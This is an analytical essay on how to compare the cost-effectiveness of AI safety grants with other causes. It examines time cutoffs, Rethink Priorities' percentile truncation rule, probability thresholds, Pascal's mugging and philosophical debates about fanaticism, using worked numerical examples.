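Factors that affect every programme partly cancel in this comparison too. Adjusting for productivity, departures from AI and the time discount cut the scores of the four student programmes by factors of about 20 to 70, but did not change their order. The student group's score fell least because some of its members were already doctoral students and would produce research soon. It ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

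The social event scores 170 times as high as paying a scientist because of an untested assumption. The score comes from assuming that people who attend an event shift their later research very slightly towards safety, then multiplying that shift by many people and many years. For the prize, the assumed shift raises the average relevance of participants' later work from 5.05 to 5.15, on a scale where adversarial robustness scores 1. These shifts come from practitioners' opinions, which the 2023 document calls "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after with those of a control group. The event also costs only $5,200, so it could not absorb a $10 million grant.

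Other evaluators can use research-years to place their own programmes on the same scale, but doing so takes some care. In a discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a commenter assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten discounted, quality-adjusted years of work, which gives 333 research-years per $1 million. But at a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career adds up to only about five years, so reaching ten would require a researcher of twice the average ability or a topic more relevant than adversarial robustness.

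The unit covers only technical research, so the campaign grant would score zero. Comparing it with the research grant would require a common measure for research-years and laws, and the obvious one is how much each reduces risk.

The same problem affects newer estimates for named projects. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch ranked video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, multiplying viewing time by weights for audience quality, the accuracy of the message and its fit with AI safety. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is for viewers to act on what they watch.

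*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) gives forecasts of how extra money would change an organisation's chance of reaching a set goal. If Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, received $1.96 million, the chance that two leading AI companies or safety institutes document those tools in official evaluations would rise from 21% to 31%. If AI Safety Camp received $50,000, the chance that recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs would rise from 16% to 26%. Each percentage point therefore costs $196,000 for Transluce and $5,000 for AI Safety Camp. AI Safety Camp is the better buy only if Transluce's goal is worth less than about 39 times as much as AI Safety Camp's, and the forecasts don't measure what either goal is worth.

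Some surveys ask people directly for the missing exchange rates. NunoSempere describes having several people say how much they value one project relative to another, then placing all the projects on a single scale. The method takes a lot of time, produces numbers that are hard to explain and depends on precise wording. One item in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* was an improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy. A respondent said that, on the most intuitive reading, 32.5 good explanatory videos would probably achieve more than that, and that any clarification would change the answer drastically.

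Few people have attempted a full comparison of organisations. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski asked donors on the funding platform Manifund to pay for one but raised no money.

### How uncertain the risk reduction is

Leaving out the value of the future removes the largest uncertainty, but the next largest can still overturn most rankings. NunoSempere's range for technical research, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, spans a factor of about 700. Suppose two grants each have a 90% chance of a true effect within a range that wide, neither can backfire, and their errors are lognormal and independent. If one grant looks twice as good as the other, it has only about a 60% chance of being better. A tenfold lead raises that to 79%, and a hundredfold lead to 95%.

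A comparison is more likely to be reliable when the grants are similar. Two grants for technical research share the uncertainty about whether technical research helps at all, so it cancels for the same reason as the value of the future. This leaves only the difference between the two teams and their plans. The research grant and the campaign grant have much less in common, so the factor of two between them would mean little if the figures came from real estimates.

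Estimates per person vary as much as estimates per dollar. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms equal one basis point. It uses three simple models to estimate how many microdooms a career averts.

- If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower risk by 10 percentage points, and each person adds the same amount, a career averts 10 microdooms.
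- If a field of 100,000 people would lower risk by 20 points, but each newcomer adds less than the one before, the next career averts 49.
- If the existing 350 people are already lowering risk by 10 points and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect, the average career averts 286 and the median career 31.

In the third model, the field's impact is five times the highest value that NunoSempere thought plausible. The model's distribution is also heavy-tailed, with an average above the 90th percentile, so a funder that picks people at random will usually get much less than the average.

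New information does not steadily narrow these ranges, because the field keeps changing and estimates go out of date sooner than they do for malaria nets. In the discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Claire Zabel pointed out that a line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that an organisation working with one political party may lose much of its expected effect after an election.

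People who use the same unit can also disagree about what a grant reduces. A commenter on the microdoom estimates argued that two people who expect 10^20 and 10^40 future people can still compare grants in microdooms. Another replied that this works only if they agree on how long the danger will last. A microdoom is a reduction in total risk over all time, and a grant that makes the next decade safer reduces that total much less if many dangerous decades follow. Prices per basis point have the same ambiguity. *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* found that published answers clustered around $1 billion, but that most respondents had not made clear whether they meant risk this century. NunoSempere gave one range for a single reduction this century and another for a reduction repeated every year.

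Definitions of the catastrophe also differ. Zhang's includes any outcome that permanently keeps the future below half its potential value. Read strictly, that includes ordinary survival if a future ten times as valuable is possible. The quality grant would then remove 0.1 basis points of existential risk, and the research grant would remove almost none, because it mostly replaces extinction with ordinary survival. If only extinction counts, the research grant reduces risk more than the quality grant does.

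## Cutting off distant times and the highest percentiles

Truncation lets a funder count only part of the future's value. On most published figures, AI safety is still more cost-effective than malaria nets even after a strict time cutoff. A percentile cutoff ranks a simulation's results from worst to best, then ignores the best ones or reduces their value. This can make the same AI safety grants look worthless or harmful.

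### Counting only people alive today

The short value sets a very strict time cutoff by counting only people alive now. By that count, the research grant saves 80,000 lives on average, at $125 each, while malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy cites Eli Lifland's estimate that work on catastrophic risks saves lives in the short term for $125 to $1,250 each. In a world of 8 billion people, that equals $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, the target price in Linch Zhang's proposal for a new funder. Lifland still thought that prioritizing this work over global health and animal welfare would probably require giving some weight to future generations.

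In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates what a country should spend if it places no value on future generations. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spreading that sum over the period gives about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

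The 5% figure depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. Jones's full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios it covers. For the US, that is roughly $300 billion, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

A donor can't use this result to choose between AI safety and malaria nets, because Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption. Malaria nets would easily beat consumption too. If a life is valued at $10 million, nets that save one for $5,000 are worth 2,000 times what they cost.

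Counting only living people also makes delay valuable. If a grant postpones extinction by 20 years without preventing it, 8 billion people gain 160 billion life-years, which is half the short value but almost none of the long value. A funder who counts only people alive now could therefore prefer a grant that slows down a dangerous technology to one that makes it slightly but permanently safer, while a funder who uses the long value would prefer the second grant.

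### Counting the next few generations

Duffy's report uses a longer horizon of 120 to 180 years, which is roughly the time until Duffy's grandchildren (120) or great-great-grandchildren (180) would die. The estimate gives equal weight to everyone who lives in that period and none to anyone later. It assumes that population and quality of life stay near today's levels or rise slightly. Duffy calls this the "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk, because it does not depend on space settlement, digital minds or a belief that the danger will soon pass.

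Duffy then simulated twelve imaginary projects that each spend $100 million. They differ in their chance of having any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of the harm if it is bad, and the number of basis points that a success removes. Six of the results, with malaria nets for comparison, are:

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Average basis points removed per $1 billion | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
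|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 |

A risk-neutral funder should expect a project to do at least ten times as much good as malaria nets if it reduces risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, which is the same as costing less than about $670 million per basis point. Duffy treats any difference smaller than tenfold as a tie because the estimates are so rough. On the same figures, Zhang's price range implies 6 to 60 times the value of malaria nets. The research grant, at 10 basis points per $1 billion, is at the favourable end. That is better than any scenario Duffy considered realistic, since Duffy's report labels scenario 10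 and the two others with very large effects as implausible.

With this horizon, the answer depends on evidence about the grant. Malaria nets are more cost-effective than a project that removes a fifth of a basis point of risk per $1 billion, but clearly less cost-effective than one that removes five basis points. At the long value, both projects would beat nets by more than fifteen orders of magnitude.

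Campaigns to get hens out of cages are a tougher competitor than malaria nets. They score 1,132 healthy life-years per $1,000 on the organisation's own estimates of how much chickens can feel, more than any scenario except the implausible ones, and 73 on much lower estimates. Some of Duffy's assumptions favour the existential risk projects, namely that every project does good on average, that a backfire never does more damage than a success prevents, and that $100 million has a fairly high chance of changing the risk at all. These results are for a risk-neutral funder, and several scenarios turn negative once Duffy penalises failure and harm.

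### Where the end date matters

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model has a default cutoff of 1,000 years. With a population of 8 billion, that gives a future of 8 × 10^12 life-years, and the research grant is worth 80 million life-years, or 800 times as much as the near-term grant. With a cutoff at 150 years, the research grant is worth 12 million life-years, or 120 times as much. The choice between these cutoffs changes the result by a factor of less than seven, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about what a research grant achieves.

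The cutoff date matters much more to the quality grant. Suppose the better future begins in year 200 and every year after that is worth ten ordinary years. The quality grant scores zero with a cutoff at 150 years, but a cutoff at 1,000 years adds nine extra years' worth of value for each of the last 800 years. Multiplied by the grant's 1-in-100,000 chance, that comes to 576 million life-years, more than seven times the research grant's score and more than three times the campaign grant's. If the better future depends on settling other star systems and begins after year 1,000, the score is zero even with the later cutoff.

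A time cutoff preserves the order of grants that reduce the same risk, but it can move a grant for improving the long-term future from last place to first. A funder who chose a 1,000-year cutoff to keep a simulation stable would have decided where that grant ranks without noticing.

### Six periods and a weight for each

For its 2026 Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities replaced the single end date with six periods. They cover the first 5 years, years 5 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 100, 100 to 500, and everything after 500. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* explains the scoring with examples from the Donor Compass, a tool that lets donors run the fund's model on their own assumptions. For each kind of benefit, the score is

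score = moral weight × sum over periods of (benefit in the period × weight of the period)

One example gives the six periods weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10. GiveWell, which funds well-tested global health programmes, does most of its good in the first five years and scores 20,024. The biosecurity fund, which works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, is credited with about 10^32 life-years in the last period. A weight of 0.10 reduces that only tenfold, so the fund scores 1.12 × 10^31. Counting only the last period, the fund would tie with GiveWell if that period's weight were about 2 × 10^-28.

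No donor can meaningfully choose a weight that small, so in practice the choice for the last period is between zero and a non-zero weight. Replying to a reader on the launch announcement, Duffy confirmed on behalf of Rethink Priorities that the results can be sensitive to any non-zero weight. The fund responds by using fourteen worldviews. Five of them, which together get 30% of the weight across worldviews, ignore everything after the first 100 years.

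Another commenter, Nick Laing, would leave out effects after 500 years, arguing that nobody has any idea what they will be. Duffy defended including them on the grounds that researchers have ways to model extinction risk over long periods and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, so at least the direction of the benefit is clear. Duffy also conceded that the model's assumption of a time of perils may be wrong.

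The last period is a problem because it has no end. In Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, the charts of benefits per year treat it as 2,000 years long, but the guide describes this as a simplification. A single weight for the whole period treats year 501 and year 1,000,000 alike. Duffy has suggested giving them different weights, and a 2023 Rethink Priorities report on how uncertainty grows with time also points towards weights that decline gradually. If the weight fell by a fixed percentage every year, the total would be finite even if the value of each year grew with the cube of time, because exponential decline eventually outpaces growth in any power of time. The donor would then have to choose the percentage, and small differences in it would greatly affect the total.

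Rethink Priorities has since changed how the weights work. In May, each worldview had one discount for each period, which combined doubts about the forecast with views about the moral importance of future people. The current method uses two factors between 0 and 1. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade or a future that turns out smaller than assumed. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that any guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary. The model also treats life-years lived by people born later as a separate kind of benefit with its own moral weight, so a donor can exclude future people without claiming that effects on them are unpredictable.

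These changes make it clearer why a donor gives the distant future little weight. They don't remove the jump at zero, because a wash-out factor of 0.001 only reduces a lead of nearly 27 orders of magnitude to nearly 24.

### The percentile rule and the fund scores

The same model offers a second kind of truncation, which applies to the best simulated results whenever they occur. Rethink Priorities calls the setting "upside skeptical" and intends it as protection against estimates that rest on speculative best cases. Each result up to the 97.5th percentile gets full weight. Above that, a result at percentile p gets

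weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

Above the 97.5th percentile, the weight falls by a factor of ten for every 0.75 percentile points, to 10% at the 98.25th percentile and 1% at the 99th. From the 99.9th percentile, the rule sets it to zero. Dividing all the weights by their average then makes up for the weight removed, and raises the weight of every result below the 97.5th percentile by about 2%.

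The walkthrough by Rethink Priorities gives these scores, based on data from 31 March 2026 and the six period weights above:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons policy (Longview) | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI (Longview) | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
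| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

A risk-neutral donor with $10 million would give all of it to the biosecurity fund, but applying the percentile rule, with nothing else changed, would move all of it to GiveWell. The rule lowers GiveWell's score by about 1% because GiveWell's best simulated results are not much better than its typical ones.

The three catastrophic-risk funds turn negative because the rule removes the rare cases in which a grant saves an enormous future but keeps the equally rare cases in which a grant destroys one. The AI fund's two scores imply that the removed results contributed about 2.76 × 10^31 to its risk-neutral score, and all the others contributed about −2.65 × 10^31. The risk-neutral score is the small difference between them, so it would have been negative even without truncation if the losses had been just over 4% larger. For the biosecurity fund,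 the losses are only about 4% of the value the rule removed.

It is therefore unclear under either setting whether the AI fund's estimated value is positive or negative. This could reflect a real belief that AI safety grants often backfire, or it could partly be chance, because averages of such skewed results converge very slowly. Rethink Priorities says on the home page of its *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident in its split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of its allocation, because the split depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much risk each area poses.

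The negative scores also show that the rule doesn't stop the largest figure from dominating. A fund at −2.71 × 10^31 does more than 10^27 times as much harm as GiveWell does good. A donor who took that number literally would pay almost anything to close the fund, because of the same speculative future that the rule was supposed to discount. One-sided trimming makes sense if estimators tend to exaggerate benefits more than harms, but in this model both depend on the same guess about how large the future is. Michael St Jules mentioned the alternative of discounting both extreme gains and extreme losses, in a discussion of animal welfare grants under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement.

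### Outcomes or changes in risk

A percentile rule ranks the results of a simulation, which can record the results for the same grant in two ways. It can record whether the grant saved humanity, led to its extinction or made no difference in each run. Or it can record how much the grant changed the probability of extinction in each run, multiplied by the value of the future. Both methods give the same average, so a risk-neutral funder can use either, but a percentile rule can give opposite answers depending on which method is used.

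In the list of actual outcomes, the research grant saves humanity in 1 run in 100,000. That run is above the 99.9th percentile, so it gets no weight, and the grant makes no difference in any other run, so its score is zero. The quality grant scores zero for the same reason. The campaign grant saves humanity in 5 runs in 100,000, which also get no weight, and dooms it in 3, which still count.

In the list of changes in risk, the research grant reduces risk by 0.1 basis points in every run. The top 2.5% of runs are no better than the rest, so the rule has no effect. The campaign grant reduces risk by 1 basis point in half of the runs and increases it by 0.6 in the other half. Shrinking the best 2.5% lowers its average reduction from 0.2 basis points to 0.18.

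| Grant | No truncation | Rule applied to actual outcomes | Rule applied to changes in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10^27 | 0 | 10^27 |
| Campaign | 2 × 10^27 | −3.1 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Quality | 9 × 10^27 | 0 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Near-term | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

These scores use the long value, but the short value gives the same pattern. When the rule applies to actual outcomes, the research grant still scores zero and the campaign grant scores about −9.8 million life-years. The rule ignores the research grant's benefit because its probability is small, however large the benefit is. The grant therefore scores zero even when an estimate that counts only present people puts it at $125 per life. Trimming the worst outcomes as well as the best would raise the campaign grant's score to zero.

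Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities draws the same distinction in its tests of risk aversion. It suggests that people could reasonably think it too strict to credit a project only if it prevents a catastrophe, and could instead credit it for any reduction in the probability of one. That seems the better approach for AI safety grants. A grant can be worth making even though it will almost certainly not save humanity by itself, just as people have good reason to buy a smoke alarm that will almost certainly never save their house.

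The published descriptions of the fund's model suggest that the rule is applied to changes in risk, but they don't settle the matter. Rethink Priorities' methodology page applies it to "simulated cost-effectiveness estimates", which could mean either changes in risk or actual outcomes. In the launch discussion, Duffy described grants as raising or lowering the probability that civilisation survives to a given year, with the value of that year counted accordingly. According to the walkthrough, the sign changes because the most likely outcome is slightly harmful. That explanation also fits changes in risk better, because the most likely actual outcome of a grant is no effect at all.

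Even so, the funds' negative scores don't necessarily mean that their grants usually increase risk. The research grant keeps its value in the table only because the calculation holds the value of the future fixed. Suppose the simulation also varies that value, using the long value in 1% of runs and the short value in the rest. Suppose too that a project lowers extinction risk by 0.1 basis points in 90% of runs and raises it by the same amount in the other 10%. Without truncation, the project is worth 8 × 10^24 life-years. Runs with lower risk and a long future make up 0.9% of the total and rank highest, so the rule removes nearly all their weight. Runs with higher risk and a long future make up 0.1% and keep their full weight. The score becomes −10^24, although the project is nine times as likely to help as to harm.

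### Choosing the percentile

Rethink Priorities describes the 97.5% threshold as "a judgment call, not a settled methodological standard" and says a different threshold would have produced different results. The exact threshold hardly matters for the research grant. If the rule applies to actual outcomes, the grant scores zero unless the threshold is above the 99.999th percentile. If the rule applies to changes in risk, with a fixed value of the future, the grant keeps its full score at any threshold.

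The threshold matters most for projects with a success rate of a few percent, which are common in AI safety. The table shows this for four projects that have the same average effect as the campaign grant, 0.2 basis points, and no effect if they fail. The last two columns apply a truncation rule to changes in risk.

| Chance of success | Basis points removed by a success | Average under the fund model's rule | Average if everything above percentile 99 is ignored |
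|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 10 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.0006 | 0 |

Under the fund model's rule, a project with a 5% chance of success keeps more than half of its value, while one with a 2% chance loses 96%. A cruder rule, ignoring everything above the 99th percentile, would leave the second project with half its value. A funder that relies on occasional large successes, like the Transformative AI Fund, would get quite different rankings from the two rules, and neither rule is supported by evidence that would show which ranking to trust.

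The current model keeps the 97.5% starting point but separates skepticism about extreme estimates from attitudes to risk. In the spring, both were options on a single list of eight profiles. A worldview can now include skepticism about the best results with or without a penalty for failure or harm. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that far-future inputs can substantially change the share going to catastrophic risks and that it is preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis.

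Rethink Priorities chose a declining weight over a simple cutoff at the 99th percentile to avoid an arbitrary jump between results that count and results that don't. But the weight still drops from 0.06% to zero at percentile 99.9, and this drop has a large effect here because results differ by twenty orders of magnitude. Suppose the rule applies to changes in risk, and the long value has a 0.2% chance of being true, with the short value true otherwise. Half of the long-future runs then fall just below percentile 99.9 and still count, so the research grant scores about 7.5 × 10^20 life-years. If the chance is 0.1% instead, all of the long-future runs fall above percentile 99.9 and get zero weight, so the score is 3.2 million life-years.

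## Ignoring very small probabilities

A probability threshold excludes any outcome less likely than a chosen figure. It is simpler than the percentile rule because it doesn't require ranking the results first. A strict threshold can reduce the value of every AI safety grant to zero, but the result depends on whose spending is evaluated and which probability is compared with the threshold.

### Pascal's mugging

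The usual argument for a threshold is Pascal's mugging, a story Bostrom published in 2009. In the version that Tarsney (2018) gives in *Exceeding Expectations*, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return the next day and use superhuman powers to provide an enormous reward. If the victim doubts this, the stranger promises more. If the victim thinks the promise has a 1-in-10^30 chance of being true and the stranger offers 10^40 life-years, giving up the wallet has an expected value of 10^10 life-years, so a risk-neutral victim has to hand it over. The victim could avoid this only if their confidence fell at least as fast as the promises grew, which Tarsney considers implausible.

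The philosopher Bradley Monton adds the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands tails. Each extra flip is half as likely and doubles the prize, so the expected prize is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A player who maximises expected value should pay any price to play, and will almost certainly end up poor. Monton (2019) concludes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

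Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that a usable rule must allow a margin of error, because everyone ignores outcomes that have no chance of happening, but nobody can reliably tell a zero chance from a minute one. Wilkinson replies in *In defence of fanaticism* that this margin would need its own margin. If people may ignore a probability of ε because it is so close to zero, they may also ignore 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every probability. When a choice has a finite number of possible outcomes, Smith's preferred version of the rule sets the threshold below the least likely one, so it ignores none of them. Both this version and Monton's threshold, which is far below 1 in 100,000, would leave all four example grants at full value.

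### What a strict threshold does to the example grants

Only a threshold much higher than Monton's would affect these grants. The table shows the results of applying four thresholds to the outcomes each grant causes, using the long value. The rule treats the campaign grant's rescues (5 in 100,000) and extinctions (3 in 100,000) as separate outcomes.

| Threshold | Research | Campaign | Quality | Near-term |
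|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 0 | 5 × 10^27 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0 | 2 × 10^27 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 100,000 |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the near-term grant ranks first because all the others are excluded. A threshold of 1 in 25,000 includes the campaign's successes but excludes its slightly rarer backfires, which makes the campaign, the riskiest grant, look two and a half times as good as it is. The quality grant goes from worthless to best between the last two rows. The choice of threshold can therefore change how AI safety grants rank against each other as well as against other causes.

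Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If they ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000, for example, the research grant scores the same as one with a hundredth of its effect.

Barrington also objects that whether people ignore a risk depends on how finely they divide outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a century. Treated as a single outcome, that is far above the threshold. But a century has about 36,500 days, so the chance of extinction on any particular day is only about 1 in 365,000. Someone who lists each day as a separate outcome would ignore the whole risk. A percentile rule avoids this problem because it removes a fixed share of the results, however finely someone divides them. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic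 De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* instead identifies negligible risks by something other than their probability.

### Donor, fund or field

A threshold of 1 in 10,000 excludes the research grant, but 100 such grants together lower extinction risk by 1 in 1,000, which is well above the threshold. Suppose a fund has $1 billion. If it judges the research grants one at a time, it will fund 100 near-term grants instead and save 10 million life-years. If it judges the 100 research grants as one programme, it will fund those, which are worth 320 million life-years even at the short value.

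The gap is wider for small donors. At the research grant's rate, a $1,000 donation lowers extinction risk by 1 in a billion, while Coefficient Giving's planned AI safety spending for 2026 would lower it by about 1 in 1,000. NunoSempere guessed that the whole AI safety community had so far lowered it by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50. The same threshold would exclude the small donation but not Coefficient Giving's spending, although both pay for the same work at the same price.

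In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen similarly notes that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different answer from ignoring them for a population. For example, if a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of 8 billion people, each of them might reasonably ignore it, but it would kill 8,000 people on average.

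According to Wilkinson, Monton focuses on a single person's choices because people live once and make too few decisions for their long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, which do average out. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that people should see each choice as part of a longer series, and that all but the most risk-averse would then want to maximise expected value every time.

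Averaging is a weak argument for AI safety because humanity can go extinct only once. Even taken together, the 100 research grants have a 99.9% chance of making no difference. A better reason to judge the field as a whole is that its donors all contribute to the same result. If each donor applied the threshold separately, a field that could reduce extinction risk by a percentage point would get no money. But passing the threshold as a field shows only that AI safety is worth funding at all. Useless projects would pass too, so funders would still have to compare grants by how much risk they remove per dollar.

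### Whether AI safety is a long shot at all

People who compare AI safety to Pascal's mugging and people who reject the comparison often have different probabilities in mind. No sensible threshold would exclude the 1% to 10% chance that experts tend to give for an AI catastrophe. The chance that one grant prevents the catastrophe is thousands of times smaller, but still far larger than the 1 in 10^30 chance in Pascal's mugging.

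A third probability is the chance that survival leads to a vast future. Suppose the long value has a 1% chance of being correct, and the short value is correct otherwise. The research grant then has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a short future and a 1-in-10-million chance of saving a long one. A threshold of 1 in a million would exclude only the second chance, so the grant would be worth about as much as it is at the short value. In this case the threshold works much like a time cutoff.

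Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, and in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the long-term effects of present choices matter most. The example supports this only for thresholds low enough to leave the long future in the estimate. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the research grant still wins, but because of its short-term benefits.

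A threshold may not apply to the grant's effect. If extinction risk is 10%, the research grant raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.001%. Survival and extinction are both fairly likely with or without the grant, and only the change in their probabilities is tiny. A rule that ignores unlikely outcomes would therefore still count the grant's full expected value. It would do the same for a grant that lowered the risk by 1 in 10^30, even though the threshold was meant to exclude such cases.

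Ignoring small differences in probability as well causes a worse problem. Suppose a funder always prefers saving one life for certain to any change in extinction risk smaller than 1 in 10,000. It would then accept an extra 1-in-20,000 risk of extinction to save one life. If the risk started at 10%, 18,000 of these trades would save 18,000 lives and make extinction certain. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against chasing tiny probabilities are untenable if people try to satisfy them in every case.

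### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any certain gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson accepts this view and illustrates it with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that has a minute chance of sustaining infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but doesn't trust the feeling. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

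One of Wilkinson's arguments moves from a safe option to a long shot in small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Giving up another millionth of that probability to save vastly more lives seems better again. After about 9.2 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas develop this choice into a general paradox in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

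A threshold blocks the series at one arbitrary step. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 1-in-9,999 chance of saving one life counts as better than a 1-in-10,001 chance of saving everyone. Wilkinson considers it absurd for the ranking to depend on such a small difference. The threshold would also be useless in practice, since nobody can estimate a grant's chance of success that precisely.

Wilkinson's other main argument is about the past, which nobody can change. The total value of the world includes everything that happened in ancient Egypt, and nobody knows exactly how good or bad that was. Suppose a donor rejects a gamble in favour of a safe option. Wilkinson shows, using only a principle that almost everyone accepts, that adding the same uncertain past to both options can make the gamble the better option. The donor's choice of charity then depends on how much the donor knows about Egypt.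 A donor could also know in advance that any discovery about the ancient Indus Valley would remove the preference for the gamble, yet still have to choose the gamble until the research was finished.

Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* holds instead that common sense requires something more moderate than fanaticism. Fanaticism also has odd results. A person who maximises expected value should prefer a ticket for the St. Petersburg game to any prize it could pay, and so should give up whatever they win to play again. Wilkinson therefore shows that a threshold has serious drawbacks, but not that fanaticism has fewer.

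### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney uses much the same mathematics as the Egypt argument but accepts that uncertainty about unrelated events can affect what people should do. In Tarsney's theory, people may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

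By itself this rules out very little. For example, a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might do harm. But a person who cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain about everything else in it. For any target total, the gamble helps if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives. It hurts if it fails and the rest of the world is less than one life above the target. When the background uncertainty is wide enough, nearby totals are about equally likely, so the gamble is about twice as likely to help as to hurt. This holds for every target, so with this uncertainty included, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

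Tarsney tests this with modest background uncertainty, a 95% chance that the rest of the world's value lies within 500 lives of its average. Each gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success at which expected value favours it | Chance of success at which it dominates doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

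The theory agrees almost exactly with expected value about the ordinary gamble. The long shot becomes mandatory only at twelve times the chance of success that expected value requires, and between those two probabilities people may take it or leave it. At any given level of background uncertainty, there is a probability below which no prize can make a gamble mandatory, so the victim of Pascal's mugging may refuse to pay. This limit applies to the combined probability of outcomes, so dividing an outcome into smaller ones makes no difference. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that any reasonable theory must very often agree with expected value but leaves people free to decide in sufficiently extreme cases.

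Wilkinson gives a condition that makes it possible to apply the theory to the example grants. For one common heavy-tailed distribution, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates a sure gain if half the width of the middle 50% of the background uncertainty is at least

sure gain ÷ probability of the prize

For the near-term and research grants, that is 100,000 ÷ (1/100,000), or 10^10 life-years. Today's population together lives that many years in about 15 months. Uncertainty about how good life was for all past people and animals is surely much greater, so a funder that cares about the total value of the world must prefer the research grant, even at the short value. A funder that counts only the difference its own grants make has no such background uncertainty and could still choose either.

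If returns are constant, budget size does not affect this comparison. A donor with a ten-thousandth of the money buys a ten-thousandth of both the sure gain and the risk reduction, so the ratio is the same for a donor, a fund or the field. But the ratio is very sensitive to how well the work succeeds. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* gives a low estimate of a 2-in-100-trillion chance of saving humanity per $1 million. On that estimate, the background uncertainty would have to reach 5 × 10^17 life-years, about 60 million years of life for today's population. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about life on other planets could be large enough to matter even for very improbable gambles.

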